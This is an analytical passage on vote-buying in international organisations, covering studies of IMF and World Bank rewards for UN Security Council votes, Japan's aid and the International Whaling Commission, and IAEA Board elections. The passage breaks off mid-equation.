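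A programme with easy conditions is worth more to a government than a strict one, because a government can lose support by cutting subsidies or public jobs. Dreher and colleagues compared the number of conditions in IMF agreements from 1997 to 2003. UN Security Council members had an average of 17 conditions, compared with 21 for other borrowers. After controlling for other factors, the difference was about three conditions.

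Only 15 of the 154 agreements in this comparison involved Council members, so the researchers call the result preliminary. A count also treats all conditions alike, although one demand to devalue the currency may be harder to meet than several demands for better statistics. The same three researchers returned to the subject in *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Conditionality?* (2010). According to a later summary by Dreher and colleagues, the conditions for Council members were narrower in scope as well as fewer. The narrower scope matters because a government can gain more from avoiding reforms in a sensitive area than from having fewer conditions.

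The 2008 study found no effect of Council membership on the size of loans. Zimbabwe borrowed 38 million special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in 1981 and 300 million in 1983, when it was on the Council, but its case is not typical. Dreher and colleagues suggest that the IMF's rules may limit the size of a loan. If so, a large shareholder could more easily help a country get a programme or softer terms than a larger loan.

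*Development Aid and International Politics* (2009), a parallel study of the World Bank by the same researchers, found that Council members received more projects. In the later data on votes, countries received about 30 percent more in World Bank loans while they sat on the Council between 1960 and 2015, a statistically significant increase. The increase in IMF loans was about 7 percent and could have been due to chance. However, these averages include both members that supported the United States and members that opposed it, and a buyer would want to pay only for support.

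### How the members voted

Extra money for Council members does not show that anyone changed a vote, because most members agree with the United States most of the time. In data for 1951 to 2004, Dreher and colleagues found that the average temporary member voted the same way as the United States on 91 percent of proposals, excluding abstentions and absences. Open defeats are also rare. Of the 2,530 proposals from 1946 to 2015 in the later data, 230 were vetoed and only 41 failed for lack of votes.

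A 2011 study of UN Security Council votes from 1951 to 2004 found that members voting with the United States were more likely to have an IMF programme and received larger loans. Neither result was statistically significant when Yemen was excluded. Yemen had opposed the use of force against Iraq in 1990 and got no IMF programme for six years. The study also found that members voting against the United States received less lending, and this result did not depend on unusual cases.

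Using votes up to 2015, Dreher and colleagues divided the observations into three groups: countries that were not on the Council, members that voted with the United States on every proposal that year, and members that disagreed with it at least once. A single dissent stands out because so many votes are unanimous. It can also weaken US public support for the use of force, which unanimous resolutions raise by 6 to 10 percentage points, according to research they cite.

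The table compares both groups of members with countries outside the Council, after allowing for each country's baseline, general changes from year to year, income and population.

| | US aid | IMF loans | World Bank loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always voted with the United States | +42% | +51% | +51% |
| Disagreed at least once | +1% | −20% | +16% |

All three increases for loyal members are statistically significant, and none of the changes for the others is. The difference between the two groups is also significant for US aid and IMF loans, but not for World Bank loans. There is therefore good evidence that Council members got more from the World Bank, but only weak evidence that they got more because of how they voted.

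The percentages are less informative than they look, because years with amounts of zero distort them, much as they did Kuziemko and Werker's aid figures. Countries had no IMF programme in about two-thirds of the years studied, and Dreher and colleagues added one million to every amount before taking logarithms. The 51 percent could therefore come mostly from countries that would otherwise have had no loan. For example, 7 in every 100 loyal members could have received an average IMF loan, about $600 million in 2015, that they would not otherwise have had, with no change for the other 93. That would be consistent with the 2008 study, in which a seat made a programme somewhat more likely but did not make loans larger.

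In that example, the extra lending would average about $42 million per loyal member per year. But the borrower has to repay it, so the payment for its votes would be much smaller. It would equal the difference in value between the IMF's terms and those the country could get elsewhere, plus the value of any conditions it escaped. A government that nobody else will lend to may value such a payment highly.

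Several checks support the link with votes. The results changed little when Dreher and colleagues controlled for how often a country had sided with the United States in the General Assembly the year before, so general friendliness toward the United States does not seem to explain them. The association came mainly from votes on important resolutions, as one would expect if the United States were buying votes. It also appeared whether or not the analysis included resolutions about Israel, on which the United States is often isolated.

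They also looked at lenders that the United States does not dominate. The United States is not a member of the Islamic Development Bank, and it has less influence at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development than at the IMF or World Bank. These banks did not lend more to members that voted with the United States, as would be expected if a country's needs explained both its votes and its loans. Each bank serves only part of the world, so the test is weaker than one with a global lender, but the result fits an explanation based on US influence better than one based on need.

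Countries other than the United States may also buy votes. In a 2018 version of the study, Dreher and colleagues found similar results for votes cast with France and the United Kingdom, but not for votes cast with China or Russia. The United States, France and the United Kingdom are all large shareholders in the IMF, but they often vote together, so it is hard to tell which country's approval a loan reflected.

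### Whether loans conceal the payment

A government that wants to buy votes may be able to use either its own aid or loans from the IMF or World Bank. Dreher and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what voters at home think of the recipient. Aid to an ally attracts little criticism, but extra aid to an unfriendly country gives the opposition something to attack. The government can instead encourage the IMF or World Bank to lend, and blame the institution or its other members if anyone complains. Dreher and colleagues call this the "dirty-work hypothesis", after an idea the economist Roland Vaubel proposed in 1986.

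Although the loan itself is not secret, the public cannot easily see who pressed for it. Concealment may also suit the recipient, because a government known for opposing the United States would look suspicious if it suddenly received US aid and began to vote with Washington.

Dreher and colleagues tested the argument by dividing countries according to their relationship with the United States before they joined the Council. One version of the test separated countries that had received any US aid from five to two years earlier from those that had not. For countries that had received aid, loyal votes on the Council were associated with more US aid but not with significantly larger loans. For the others, loyal votes were associated with more than 200 percent more IMF lending and more than 150 percent more World Bank lending, but no extra aid. These lending figures are based on only about 20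 percent of the observations, and the problem with years of no lending applies to them too.

Another version used votes in the General Assembly to measure friendliness. These votes are a reasonable guide to American opinion, since the countries that vote with the United States tend to be the ones that Americans view favourably in Gallup polls. The State Department also reports the votes to Congress every year. Again, friendly states received aid for loyal votes on the Council, while the least friendly received about 100 percent more IMF lending.

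Bangladesh fits this pattern. In 1979 it began voting against the United States more often in the General Assembly, and US aid fell. But on the Council it supported the US position on several questions, including a resolution calling on Iran to release American hostages. IMF commitments to Bangladesh rose from zero to $85 million in 1979 and $400 million in 1980. World Bank commitments rose from $156 million in 1978 to $417 million in 1980.

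Ecuador is a less convincing example. Its World Bank lending rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, but its Council term did not start until 1991, when lending fell to $173 million. The 1990 increase could not have been a reward for votes Ecuador had not yet cast, though the World Bank might have been investing in goodwill on behalf of its shareholders.

The evidence that unfriendly states receive IMF loans instead of US aid is stronger than the evidence that concealment is the reason. US law may be another reason. From 1983 to 1990 it restricted aid to countries that consistently opposed the United States at the UN, so a president who wanted to reward one of them might have had to use the IMF. The IMF is also more practical where the United States has no aid programme, because the United States has no projects there to enlarge and may have no staff to run new ones, whereas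 the IMF can lend to almost any member.

The case of Russia, which Dreher and colleagues used to introduce the 2018 version, shows that a government can use the IMF to fund a policy without hiding its own role. US aid to Russia came under pressure at home and fell from $2.5 billion in 1994 to about $500 million a year between 1996 and 1998. Meanwhile, the IMF approved increasingly large loans, reaching $18 billion in 1998. The US seems to have shifted its support to the IMF, but President Clinton was open about his part, saying of the loan, "I do support it strongly." The IMF provided money that was hard to get from Congress, whether or not voters knew who was behind it. The loans were also meant to stabilize Russia, not to buy votes.

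One could test concealment directly by checking whether loans increase when the president has more to fear from exposure. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008) ran a similar test. They expected a president to rely more on the IMF when the other party controlled at least part of Congress. Lending to Council members was more common in those years, but the result did not hold up when they added controls.

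Another test would use the IMF's increased openness. Until the late 1990s, the IMF withheld the details of its programmes for years, but then it began to post them online. If secrecy made loans useful for paying Council members, publication should have made them less useful. The later study found no clear change in the pattern over the decades, although voters cannot learn from a programme's details which government lobbied for it.

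The two studies of votes also disagree about whom the United States tries to influence. The 2011 study found that the IMF lent less to friendly states when they voted against the United States, but did not penalize opponents for doing so. The study concluded that Washington did not use political capital on its enemies. In the later study, the extra IMF loans went to politically distant states that voted with the United States. A government could both punish disloyal friends and reward cooperative opponents, but the studies draw opposing conclusions from overlapping data, so the claim about unfriendly states needs independent confirmation.

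### Whether a reward shows that a vote changed

Suppose 100 countries serve on the Council and 50 of them would always vote with the United States without being paid. The United States gives extra money to every member that votes with it. If the money changes no votes, 50 countries receive it and 50 do not. If it changes ten countries' votes, 60 receive it and 40 do not. In both cases a researcher would find extra money for members that voted with the United States and none for the rest. The cases differ in how many members voted with the United States, and nobody can observe how many would have done so without the money.

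The example also shows why changing a vote can cost more than the amount paid to each voter. When the rewards persuade ten countries, the United States pays 60, so each changed vote costs it six payments. It could save money by paying only the ten, but it would have to know which they are, and its friends might hesitate if they saw it paying only doubtful voters.

The timing of a payment does not by itself show whether it changed a country's vote. A payment after the vote may be an unexpected reward, or it may fulfil an earlier promise. A payment before the vote may go to a country that the donor already expects to agree. In November 1990, for example, China abstained instead of using its veto when the UN Security Council authorized force against Iraq. US Representative Henry Gonzalez later said that the US administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately after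 the vote. The timing suggests a deal, but it does not show that China would otherwise have vetoed the resolution.

Rewards can also affect later votes. A government that joins the Council after seeing loyal members get loans may expect the same treatment, even if nobody makes it an offer. A payment that changed no vote when the United States made it could then help win votes from other countries. The practice as a whole would influence the Council even if no single payment bought a particular vote.

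A change in one country's behaviour would be better evidence, but Zimbabwe's case is ambiguous. In 1991 it voted for two resolutions on Iraq and then failed to support Resolution 688. According to the journalist John Pilger, the IMF threatened it with new conditions, after which it supported eleven more resolutions on Iraq. But Resolution 688 condemned Iraq's repression of its own people, which some governments considered an internal matter. A government could oppose it on that ground and still support measures dealing with the invasion of Kuwait and its aftermath. Zimbabwe had also voted with the United States twice before the reported threat. It did not sign its IMF programme until 1992, so any threat in 1991 concerned a loan it was still hoping to get.

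The vote data therefore provide good evidence that the United States rewards loyal members, especially with its own aid, and fairly good evidence that it also does so through the IMF. They do not show how many votes the rewards changed. The International Whaling Commission is a better place to look for changed votes, because its members split into two lasting blocs instead of agreeing on almost everything.

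### Switzerland's voting group

Switzerland used aid to build a lasting coalition rather than to seek support on single votes. When it joined the IMF and World Bank in 1992, it wanted a seat on their executive boards. The largest shareholders have their own seats, but most countries have to form voting groups that each elect a director. Switzerland did not have enough votes to be sure of a seat by itself, so it formed a group with Poland and several newly independent Central Asian states, and a Swiss director represented them all.

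Vreeland (2011), in *Foreign Aid and Global Governance*, found that countries in Switzerland's voting group received more Swiss aid than their needs and other characteristics would predict. A director casts the whole group's votes on every decision, so Switzerland, unlike a buyer of votes on the Security Council, did not have to bargain again whenever a loan came before the board. It also gained a voice in the board's discussions, which matters more than the vote count because the board usually decides by consensus.

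A seat on the board is also easier to link to the aid than a vote in the Council. Switzerland needed its partners' votes to get the seat, and the group's membership is public. It is uncertain whether the partners would have joined without the extra aid. They needed a director too, and a Swiss one could speak for them in discussions about their loans. Some might have joined for that service alone, while others could have joined a different group if Switzerland had offered too little.

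Groups elect their directors every two years, and a partner that feels neglected can leave. Switzerland therefore has a reason to keep paying its partners even when nothing important is on the agenda, whereas a government that buys a vote in the Security Council can stop paying when the member's term ends.

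## The International Whaling Commission

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty. Critics have long accused Japan of using aid to build a coalition there, much as Switzerland used aid to hold together a voting group at the IMF. The main aid donors in the IWC have kept to the same sides since 1982, with Japan supporting whaling and the United States, the United Kingdom and France opposing it.

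### Membership and voting rules

Any state can join the Commission for a modest fee, whether or not it has a coast. Each member has one vote. A simple majority of those voting can pass a resolution, but changes to the Schedule, the part of the treaty that holds the binding rules on whaling, need three quarters of those voting. The Council of the EU restated this rule in 2026. The moratorium on commercial whaling is in the Schedule, so lifting it also takes three quarters. Christian Dippel's *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* gives the threshold as two-thirds, but the treaty text on the US government's GovInfo site sets it at three quarters.

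The same rule makes new protections for whales easy to block. If 60 members vote, 45 can create a sanctuary and 16 can stop it, so each vote against cancels three in favour.

Members vote openly. Japan, which has been accused of buying votes, proposed a secret ballot at every meeting from 2001 to 2006. A secret ballot would have prevented a buyer from checking how members voted, but Dippel suggests that it might also have made votes cheaper by shielding governments that supported whaling from public criticism. A poll for the World Wildlife Fund indicated that whaling had little public support in most of the countries that voted for it.

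### Recruitment by both sides

In an organization that any state can join, such as the International Whaling Commission, a state buying votes can recruit new members as well as win over existing ones. On the Security Council, it has to deal with whichever members the General Assembly has elected. A government with no interest in whaling may ask little for joining, and it doesn't have to justify a change of position.

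Opponents of whaling did this first. The Commission's early members all had whaling industries. Its secretary, Ray Gambell, told The Christian Science Monitor for *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales* (2000) that membership grew from 17 to almost 40 between 1978 and 1982. The newcomers included landlocked Switzerland and several Caribbean islands. In 1982 the enlarged Commission voted for the moratorium, which took effect in 1986. British diplomats have allegedly persuaded many other countries to join, though Dippel notes that nobody accuses them of offering aid in exchange.

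Japan then won over some of the countries its opponents had brought in. Greenpeace's *Vote buying* (2001), a campaign briefing that draws heavily on Japanese newspapers, reports that St Lucia and St Vincent and the Grenadines, which had both voted for the moratorium in 1982, changed sides in 1986, two weeks after their prime ministers visited Tokyo to seek aid and investment. In 1987, each received about 290 million yen for fisheries. Antigua and Barbuda opposed Japan until 1995, changed its delegate in 1996 and voted with Japan on every proposal in 1997, the year Japan gave it 1,286 million yen for fish-landing facilities.

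In June 1999 the Associated Press reported, citing Japanese officials, that Japan hoped to "coax developing countries to join" the Commission by giving them financial assistance. A week later, pro-whaling members of Japan's ruling party set a target of 13 new members. That August a Japanese vice-minister visited Zimbabwe, Namibia and Guinea and asked all three to join. Guinea attended its first meeting in 2000 and, according to Greenpeace, voted with Japan on six proposals and missed the other two.

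The 1999 report is unusually direct evidence, because officials rarely say in public that they intend aid to win votes. But the reported plan was to pay countries to join, and new members could still vote as they liked. Most recruits did vote with Japan almost every time. Panama was an exception, agreeing with Japan on nearly every proposal from 2001 to 2003, on 44 percent in 2004 and on none in 2005 and 2006.

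By 2005, Japan's bloc included 25 aid recipients, about 65 percent of all those in the Commission. Its members in this period included Mongolia and Mali, which are landlocked.

### Dominica

Dominica, a Caribbean island with about 70,000 people, had belonged to the Commission in the early 1980s but left without ever attending a meeting. To rejoin and vote in 1992, it had to pay more than £25,000 in old debts as well as its new fees. Greenpeace reports that Dominica supported Japan in all four votes that mattered to Japan that year and abstained in the other four. Dippel puts Dominica's agreement with Japan at 38 percent, which would be three votes out of eight.

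Two months after the meeting, Dominica's prime minister, Eugenia Charles, visited Tokyo. Japan's prime minister thanked her for supporting its effort to end the whaling ban, and his government announced that it would send a mission to study aid for a fishing complex. In 1993 a Japanese fisheries newspaper put the aid at up to 617 million yen. When Dominica's whaling commissioner visited a Japanese whaling town that year, he said that a small country sometimes needed Japan's economic help, but that in the Commission "we have a vote equal to a big country."

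Dominica's government was poor and paid £25,000 to return to a body it had ignored, so it probably expected something in exchange. But this does not show that Japan made an offer before the vote, and Dominica's support was uneven at first. It agreed with Japan on 92 percent of proposals in 1993 and 60 percent in 1994, and it did not attend in 1996. From 1997 to 2006 it voted with Japan every time.

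In 2000, Dominica's cabinet decided to abstain on a proposed South Pacific whale sanctuary, but the country's delegate voted against it on the prime minister's instructions. The environment minister, Atherton Martin, resigned and said that Japan had threatened to withdraw money for two fish-processing plants and was also paying Dominica's dues. Dominica's commissioner, Lloyd Pascal, denied this and told The Christian Science Monitor that the vote followed "a policy principle." If Martin was right, aid changed Dominica's vote from an abstention to a no, and the cabinet's decision is rare evidence of how a country might have voted without pressure. His account came from inside the government, but he was also a well-known environmentalist, and Pascal accused him of trying to destabilize that government.

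The sanctuary proposal failed, and Australia's environment minister blamed the six Caribbean countries that voted against it. Japan's coalition could now block changes to the Schedule.

### The one-vote majority of 2006

The coalition won its first majority at the 2006 meeting in St Kitts and Nevis. The St Kitts and Nevis Declaration, which called the moratorium "no longer necessary", passed by 33 votes to 32, according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. It was a resolution, so it left the moratorium in force.

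A campaigner quoted in that report said that Denmark's vote had made the difference. The same was true of each of the 33 votes for the declaration, which would have failed if any one of those countries had voted against it. Because Denmark gives aid and does not receive it, the majority depended on a vote that Japan's aid could not have bought, whatever that aid had achieved with other members.

Within a week, the Japanese government answered a parliamentary question about its fisheries aid. The figures for the previous year, which McNeill reported in *Japanese 'vote-buying' could spell a disaster for dwindling whale numbers*, were:

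| Recipient | Japanese fisheries aid, 2005 |
|---|---|
| Nicaragua | €8.1 million |
| St Kitts and Nevis | €4.2 million (617 million yen) |
| Palau | €3.9 million |

All three countries voted for the declaration. McNeill presents the reply as an admission that Japan bought the vote, but the government disclosed only that it had given aid, not that it had done so in exchange for votes. Japan might also have given some of the money anyway, so the sums can't be treated as the price of the three votes. St Kitts and Nevis had been voting with Japan since 1999, so a payment in 2005 could at most have kept its support.

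The majority also shows the limits of recruitment. Dippel sets out a model in which a buyer starts with $p$ supporters and $a$ opponents. It can recruit $b_1$ new members, persuade $b_2$ opponents to change sides or pay $b_3$ opponents to stay away. Its share of the vote is then

$$k = \frac{p + b_1 + b_2}{p + a + b_1 - b_3}$$

Starting from 33 votes to 32, Japan could have reached three quarters of the vote by winning over 16 opponents (49 votes out of 65) or by keeping 21 of them away (33 out of 44). With recruits alone, it would have needed 63 (96 out of 128), or about half the countries still outside the Commission. Because a recruit adds to the total as well as to the buyer's side, a buyer seeking a three-quarters majority needs about four recruits to match the effect of winning over one opponent, compared with two for a simple majority.

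The anti-whaling bloc that opposed Japan was also growing. The number of rich countries in it rose by seven after 2000, and many of the newcomers had recently joined the European Union.

### Japanese aid compared with other donors' aid

Case histories tend to feature countries whose votes changed along with the money they received. To look for a general pattern, Dippel compared aid from Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom and France to 148 countries between 1982 and 2006. Records of the Commission's votes were available from 1991. He placed a country in Japan's bloc in any year when it agreed with Japan on more than 75 percent of proposals, and in the opposing bloc when it agreed on less than 25 percent. The other donors rarely voted with Japan. In 163 votes, the United Kingdom did so four times and the United States twice.

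Comparing donors on both sides helps rule out the possibility that rising countries simply tend both to join the commission and to receive more aid. If that were so, British, French and American aid should also rise when a country joins Japan's bloc.

Dippel's equation makes this comparison for every donor $j$, recipient $i$ and year $t$:

$$\text{Aid}_{ijt} = \mu_{ij} + \lambda_{jt} + (\alpha_1 \text{Pro}_j + \alpha_2 \text{Anti}_j)\,\text{VotePro}_{it} + \beta_j X_{ijt} + T_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

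Aid is measured in dollars per head of the recipient's population. The baselines $\mu_{ij}$ and year terms $\lambda_{jt}$ work as in Kuziemko and Werker's equation, except that each donor has its own set. $T_{ijt}$ allows for regional trends. $X_{ijt}$ contains other influences, including trade and how often the recipient agreed with the donor in the UN General Assembly. $\text{VotePro}_{it}$ is 1 when the recipient votes with Japan's bloc. $\text{Pro}_j$ is 1 for Japan and $\text{Anti}_j$ is 1 for the other three donors, so $\alpha_1$ is the change in Japan's aid and $\alpha_2$ is the average change in aid from each of the others.

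Japan gave a country about $11 more aid per head in years when it voted with Japan's bloc, a large increase given that Japan's aid averaged $7 per head across all 148 countries. The other three donors each gave about $8 to $12 less in those years. The pattern also appears when only years of Commission membership are compared, so it does not come only from countries that had just joined. Dippel found no sign that anyone rewarded votes against whaling.

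He then estimated aid in each year around the time a country joined Japan's bloc, either by entering the Commission or by changing sides. The figures below are changes in dollars per person, compared with aid more than five years before joining.

| Year | Japan | Average of the other three donors |
|---|---|---|
| Five years before joining | +7.0 | −2.7 |
| Four years before | −4.2 | −6.9 |
| Three years before | −0.1 | −8.6* |
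| Two years before | −0.4 | −12.1* |
| One year before | 0.0 | −12.2* |
| Year of joining | +6.1 | −12.0* |
| One year after | +9.3* | −14.5* |
| Two years after | +18.2* | −17.6* |
| Three or more years after | +18.5* | −19.5* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Japan's aid to a country does not rise steadily before the country joins the Commission, but then increases over two years and stays higher. If Japan was buying votes, it was therefore paying mainly after countries joined, and new members had to trust that it would pay. Its record with earlier recruits would have made that promise more credible.

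The other donors had been cutting aid for years before the country joined. Dippel suggests that countries losing Western aid were more likely to move to Japan's side, although he cannot tell whether Japan approached them. These countries would be natural targets because a government that has just lost part of its budget will probably accept a smaller payment.

It is less clear that the three donors punished countries for joining. Their aid kept falling afterwards, but Dippel found no separate effect in the full sample once he allowed for the existing downward trend. Some punishment still appears when he looks only at years in which countries were members. The amounts also make deliberate punishment somewhat hard to believe. After a country joined, each of the three gave about $7 less per head than in the year before. The total loss of some $20 roughly cancels the gain from Japan, so a government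 that expected it would have had little reason to sell its vote.

For a country of Dominica's size, $18 per head is about $1.3 million a year. That is a more useful guide to the price of a small island's vote than the sums for single fishing complexes, which Japan paid for only every few years. Applying the figure to large countries would be wrong, because it would put the price of a vote from a country of 40 million people at $720 million a year. A handful of small Caribbean islands account for most of the Japanese result, and the study contains little information about what Japan gave larger recruits.

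Dippel's method also cannot rule out another factor that raises Japanese aid and lowers Western aid at the same time. A former British colony that was loosening its ties with Britain and strengthening those with Japan might see both changes in aid and also vote for whaling. Controlling for trade and General Assembly votes reduces this problem but may not remove it, since a deal on fishing rights, for example, might not appear in either.

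The timing is also less clear when Dippel measures aid in logarithms, which capture proportional changes and leave out years without aid. Japan's aid is then already significantly higher five years before a country joins. It still increases strongly afterwards, and the estimates imply about 3.5 times as much aid two years after joining as in the year before joining.

Two other studies also found that Japan's aid was related to whaling votes. One of them, Miller and Dolsak's *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (2007), reported a significant association, but it disappeared when Dippel repeated the analysis and compared each country with itself over time. The association may therefore reflect lasting differences between Japan's friends and other countries.

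*Japan and the International Whaling Commission* (2008), an unpublished conference paper, covered a longer period, from 1973 to 2005. It used a gravity model, a type of model economists developed to predict trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them. A modified version can estimate how much aid a donor would normally give each recipient. The paper found that Japan's aid policy was generally generous and conventional, but that Japan set aside some of its usual principles where the IWC was concerned, "to possibly influence vote outcomes." This agrees with Dippel's result but is weaker evidence, because the paper looked only at Japan's aid and did not compare it with aid from donors on the other side.

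### Japan's defence

Japan has consistently denied buying votes. In 2000 Joji Morishita, a spokesman for its delegation, said that Japan helped 150 countries or more, and that if it were buying votes, all of them should be supporting it in the Commission. In a press release carried by Scoop, *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), another Japanese official, Masayuki Komatsu, pointed out that the largest sums of aid went to opponents of whaling. He said India had received 187 times as much as St Vincent and the Grenadines, and Brazil 120 times as much as Antigua and Barbuda. In his own table, the figure of 187 fits St Lucia, and the figure for St Vincent should have been about 225, which would have supported his argument more strongly.

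The table below adds rough population figures to his totals.

| Country | Side | Japanese aid | Population | Aid per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Against whaling | $7,028 million | 1.05 billion | $7 |
| Brazil | Against | $1,411 million | 175 million | $8 |
| St Lucia | With Japan | $37.5 million | 160,000 | $230 |
| Dominica | With Japan | $27.7 million | 70,000 | $400 |
| Antigua and Barbuda | With Japan | $11.9 million | 75,000 | $160 |
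| St Kitts and Nevis | With Japan | $2.0 million | 45,000 | $40 |

Japan's supporters received far more aid per head. But this does not prove the accusation either, because small islands usually get more aid per head from every donor. Dominica and Grenada, for example, had also received large amounts per head from Japan's opponents.

Komatsu's point shows that Japan gives most of its aid for reasons unrelated to whaling, but not that whaling never affects the amount. India's vote counts no more than Dominica's, and a sum large enough to matter to India could buy the votes of many small islands. A country buying votes would therefore not try to buy India's, but would still give India aid for other reasons. Testing the charge requires comparing the same country's aid before and after its vote changed. Dippel found that the aid rose, and neither Morishita's argument nor Komatsu's explains why.

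Their case is stronger on whether aid changed any votes. Komatsu noted that Caribbean countries eat whale and dolphin meat and that St Vincent has its own whaling quota. Governments that depend on fishing might sincerely object to a ban on catching species that are not endangered. Japan could have rewarded them for votes they wanted to cast anyway, and Dippel's results would look much the same. This explanation works less well for Antigua, which reversed its position within two years, or for Mongolia, which has no coast.

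### The 2010 newspaper sting

Shortly before the Commission's 2010 meeting in Morocco, the *Sunday Times* of London tested whether votes were for sale. Its reporters posed as representatives of a Swiss billionaire who wanted votes against whaling, and secretly filmed their negotiations with officials from six developing countries. According to *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet*, an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Observer, the officials indicated that any offer would have to exceed what Japan already gave them. Tanzania's chief delegate said he had accepted trips to Japan but declined the "massages" he was offered in his hotel room there.

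The newspaper also found that a $6,000 hotel bill for the meeting's acting chairman, Anthony Liverpool, had been prepaid with a credit card that it traced to a Japanese travel company in Houston. Liverpool, who was also Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to Japan, confirmed that Japanese interests had paid and said there was "nothing extremely odd about that." A Japanese official again denied wrongdoing and said that supporting developing countries was national policy.

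The recordings, unlike the aid figures, provide direct evidence about reservation prices. Officials who voted with Japan were willing to discuss voting the other way for more money, which is hard to reconcile with voting on principle. But they had a reason to exaggerate how much Japan gave, because they were bargaining over a price. No sale took place, so the sting cannot show whether they would have delivered the votes. The sting also mixed aid to governments with benefits to the officials themselves, which are closer to ordinary bribery.

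### Japan's withdrawal and the record to 2026

The Commission largely stopped voting on contested questions in 2007, and Japan never came close to the three-quarters majority it needed. Japan had always been free to leave, but Dippel suggests that the risk of trade restrictions and of losing access to foreign fishing grounds had made leaving too costly.

In December 2018, after the Commission had rejected another Japanese attempt to restart commercial whaling, Japan announced that it would leave by 30 June 2019. It said it would hunt commercially in its own waters and stop hunting in the Antarctic, according to Protothema's *Japan to resume commercial whaling next year after pulling out of IWC* (2018). Japan had sought votes for decades without ending the moratorium, and it got part of what it wanted by leaving.

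Japan's former allies have continued to press for whaling. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a pro-whaling resolution at the 2022, 2024 and 2026 meetings, according to OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution*. The pro-whaling coalition once had a bare majority, but none of these resolutions came to a vote. Antigua and Barbuda withdrew the 2024 version because of strong opposition. Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored the 2026 version, and Grenada withdrew it on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026).

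Opponents can still block changes to the Schedule, which require a three-quarters majority. In 2024 a proposal by Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary fell one vote short, according to the press release *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium* (Presseportal, 2024). In 2026 it fell four votes short. *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger*, a German news agency report published by taz, lists Norway, Ivory Coast and several Caribbean countries among the opponents.

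Attendance matters almost as much as persuasion in such close votes. Alberts writes that all 89 of the Commission's members attended the 2026 meeting, but taz puts the number at just over 60. The lower figure is more plausible because Greenpeace named Finland and Luxembourg as absent supporters of the sanctuary. Their two votes would not have been enough in 2026, but a single absent supporter could have decided the result in 2024.

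Campaigners say Japan still directs its old allies. Humane Society International says Japan "continues to project its pro-whaling influence" through them. The allies' behaviour fits that claim, but it also fits Japan's account that these countries supported whaling out of conviction and had no reason to stop when Japan left. Data on Japan's aid since 2019 could help distinguish the two explanations. If aid fell and the countries kept voting the same way, money would be a poor explanation for their current votes, though it might still explain why some of them joined.

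## The IAEA Board of Governors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its Board of Governors has a fixed number of seats, so a government cannot add votes by persuading new countries to join, as Japan could at the whaling commission. In 2005 and 2006 the Board passed resolutions against Iran. India voted for both while it was waiting for the US Congress to approve a nuclear deal, and a former US official later described India's votes as "coerced".

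### Seats and majorities

The Board has 35 members, 13 designated and 22 elected, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors*. Each year the outgoing Board designates the countries with the most advanced nuclear industries, worldwide or in their region. Most designated members, including the United States, Russia and India, always serve. The General Conference, in which every member state has a seat, elects the others for two years. A vote-buyer could therefore deal with the same designated members for decades, but would face eleven newly elected ones every autumn.

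Developing countries objected to this design from the start. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, quotes India's delegate at the 1956 negotiations, who warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation". The Agency's members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board, but by 2026 the amendment had not entered into force.

The Board supervises inspections, approves inspection agreements with individual states and appoints the Director General with the General Conference's approval. It can also find that a state has broken its obligations and report that state to the UN Security Council.

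Under the Agency's Statute, most decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, but the budget and the choice of a Director General need two-thirds. Abstentions do not count as votes. If all 35 members vote yes or no, a simple majority is 18, a two-thirds majority is 24, and 12 members can block a decision that needs two-thirds. If 12 members abstain, 12 of the remaining 23 can pass an ordinary resolution.

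The Board used to decide almost all questions by consensus. It voted only twice in the two decades before September 2005, both times about North Korea, according to Rediff's *India votes to refer Iran to UNSC* (2005).

### The 2009 contest for Director General

A single vote mattered most in 2009, when Yukiya Amano of Japan and Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa competed to lead the Agency. Electricity Forum reports that Amano led in six rounds of voting over two days in March but never reached the required two-thirds. He got 23 votes in an early round, one short of the 24 he needed. In a later round, an abstention lowered the threshold to 23, but he got only 22.

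Amano won in July by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. In March, when all 35 members voted, 23 votes had not been enough. In a contest this close, a candidate's supporters only need to persuade one opponent to abstain.

Electricity Forum's account of the March ballots mentions no inducements. The Board chooses a Director General by secret ballot, so a buyer would have had trouble checking how a member voted. Japan had the means to reward supporters, since it gave aid to many countries and was the second-largest donor to the Agency's assistance fund. A study could compare Japanese aid to Board members and to other countries around 2009, as Dippel did for whaling. Without such evidence, Japan's record in the whaling commission does not justify concluding that it paid for votes here.

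### Technical assistance for Board members

The Agency's technical cooperation programme provides training, equipment and expert advice in fields such as cancer treatment, farming and reactor safety. Governments submit proposals, Agency staff review them, and the Board gives final approval. The United States pays about a quarter of the cost.

*Who Gets What from IOs?* (Getmansky 2017) tests whether a seat on the Board brings a country more of this assistance. The data cover 157 member states from 2004 to 2012, and countries received assistance in 78 percent of the 1,313 annual observations. The sums were small, averaging about $403,000 per country per year in 2009 dollars, compared with the roughly $16 million a year in extra US aid that Kuziemko and Werker linked to a Security Council seat.

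Getmansky measured how far each country's policy preferences were from those of the United States by comparing their votes in the UN General Assembly. The scale runs from 0, for full agreement, to 1. A logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, then related assistance to Board membership, this distance and other influences such as income, population and armed conflict. In this model, a Board seat changes the logarithm of the odds of receiving assistance by

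$$-6.58 + 14.55\,d$$

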